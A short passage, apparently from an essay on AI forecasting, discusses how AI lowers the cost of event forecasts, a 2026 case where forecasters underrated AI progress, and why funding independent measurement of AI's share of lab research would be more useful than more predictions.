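AI systems have also made ordinary event forecasts much cheaper. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. With AI forecasts, planners can update the odds of many events often and look more closely at events whose odds are near a level that would change a decision. They should be more cautious with forecasts of AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year,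 and it solved one in September.

When forecasts are easy to produce, good data becomes more valuable, because a forecaster without access to a lab's records can't work out what share of its research AI is doing. Sarma and colleagues consider that share the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains in ability. The labs are best placed to measure it, but each has reasons not to be the only one publishing it, including competition and fear of regulation. Extra money for forecasting would therefore probably do more good if it paid for shared measurements and independent access to the labs than if it paid for more predictions about which lab will win.
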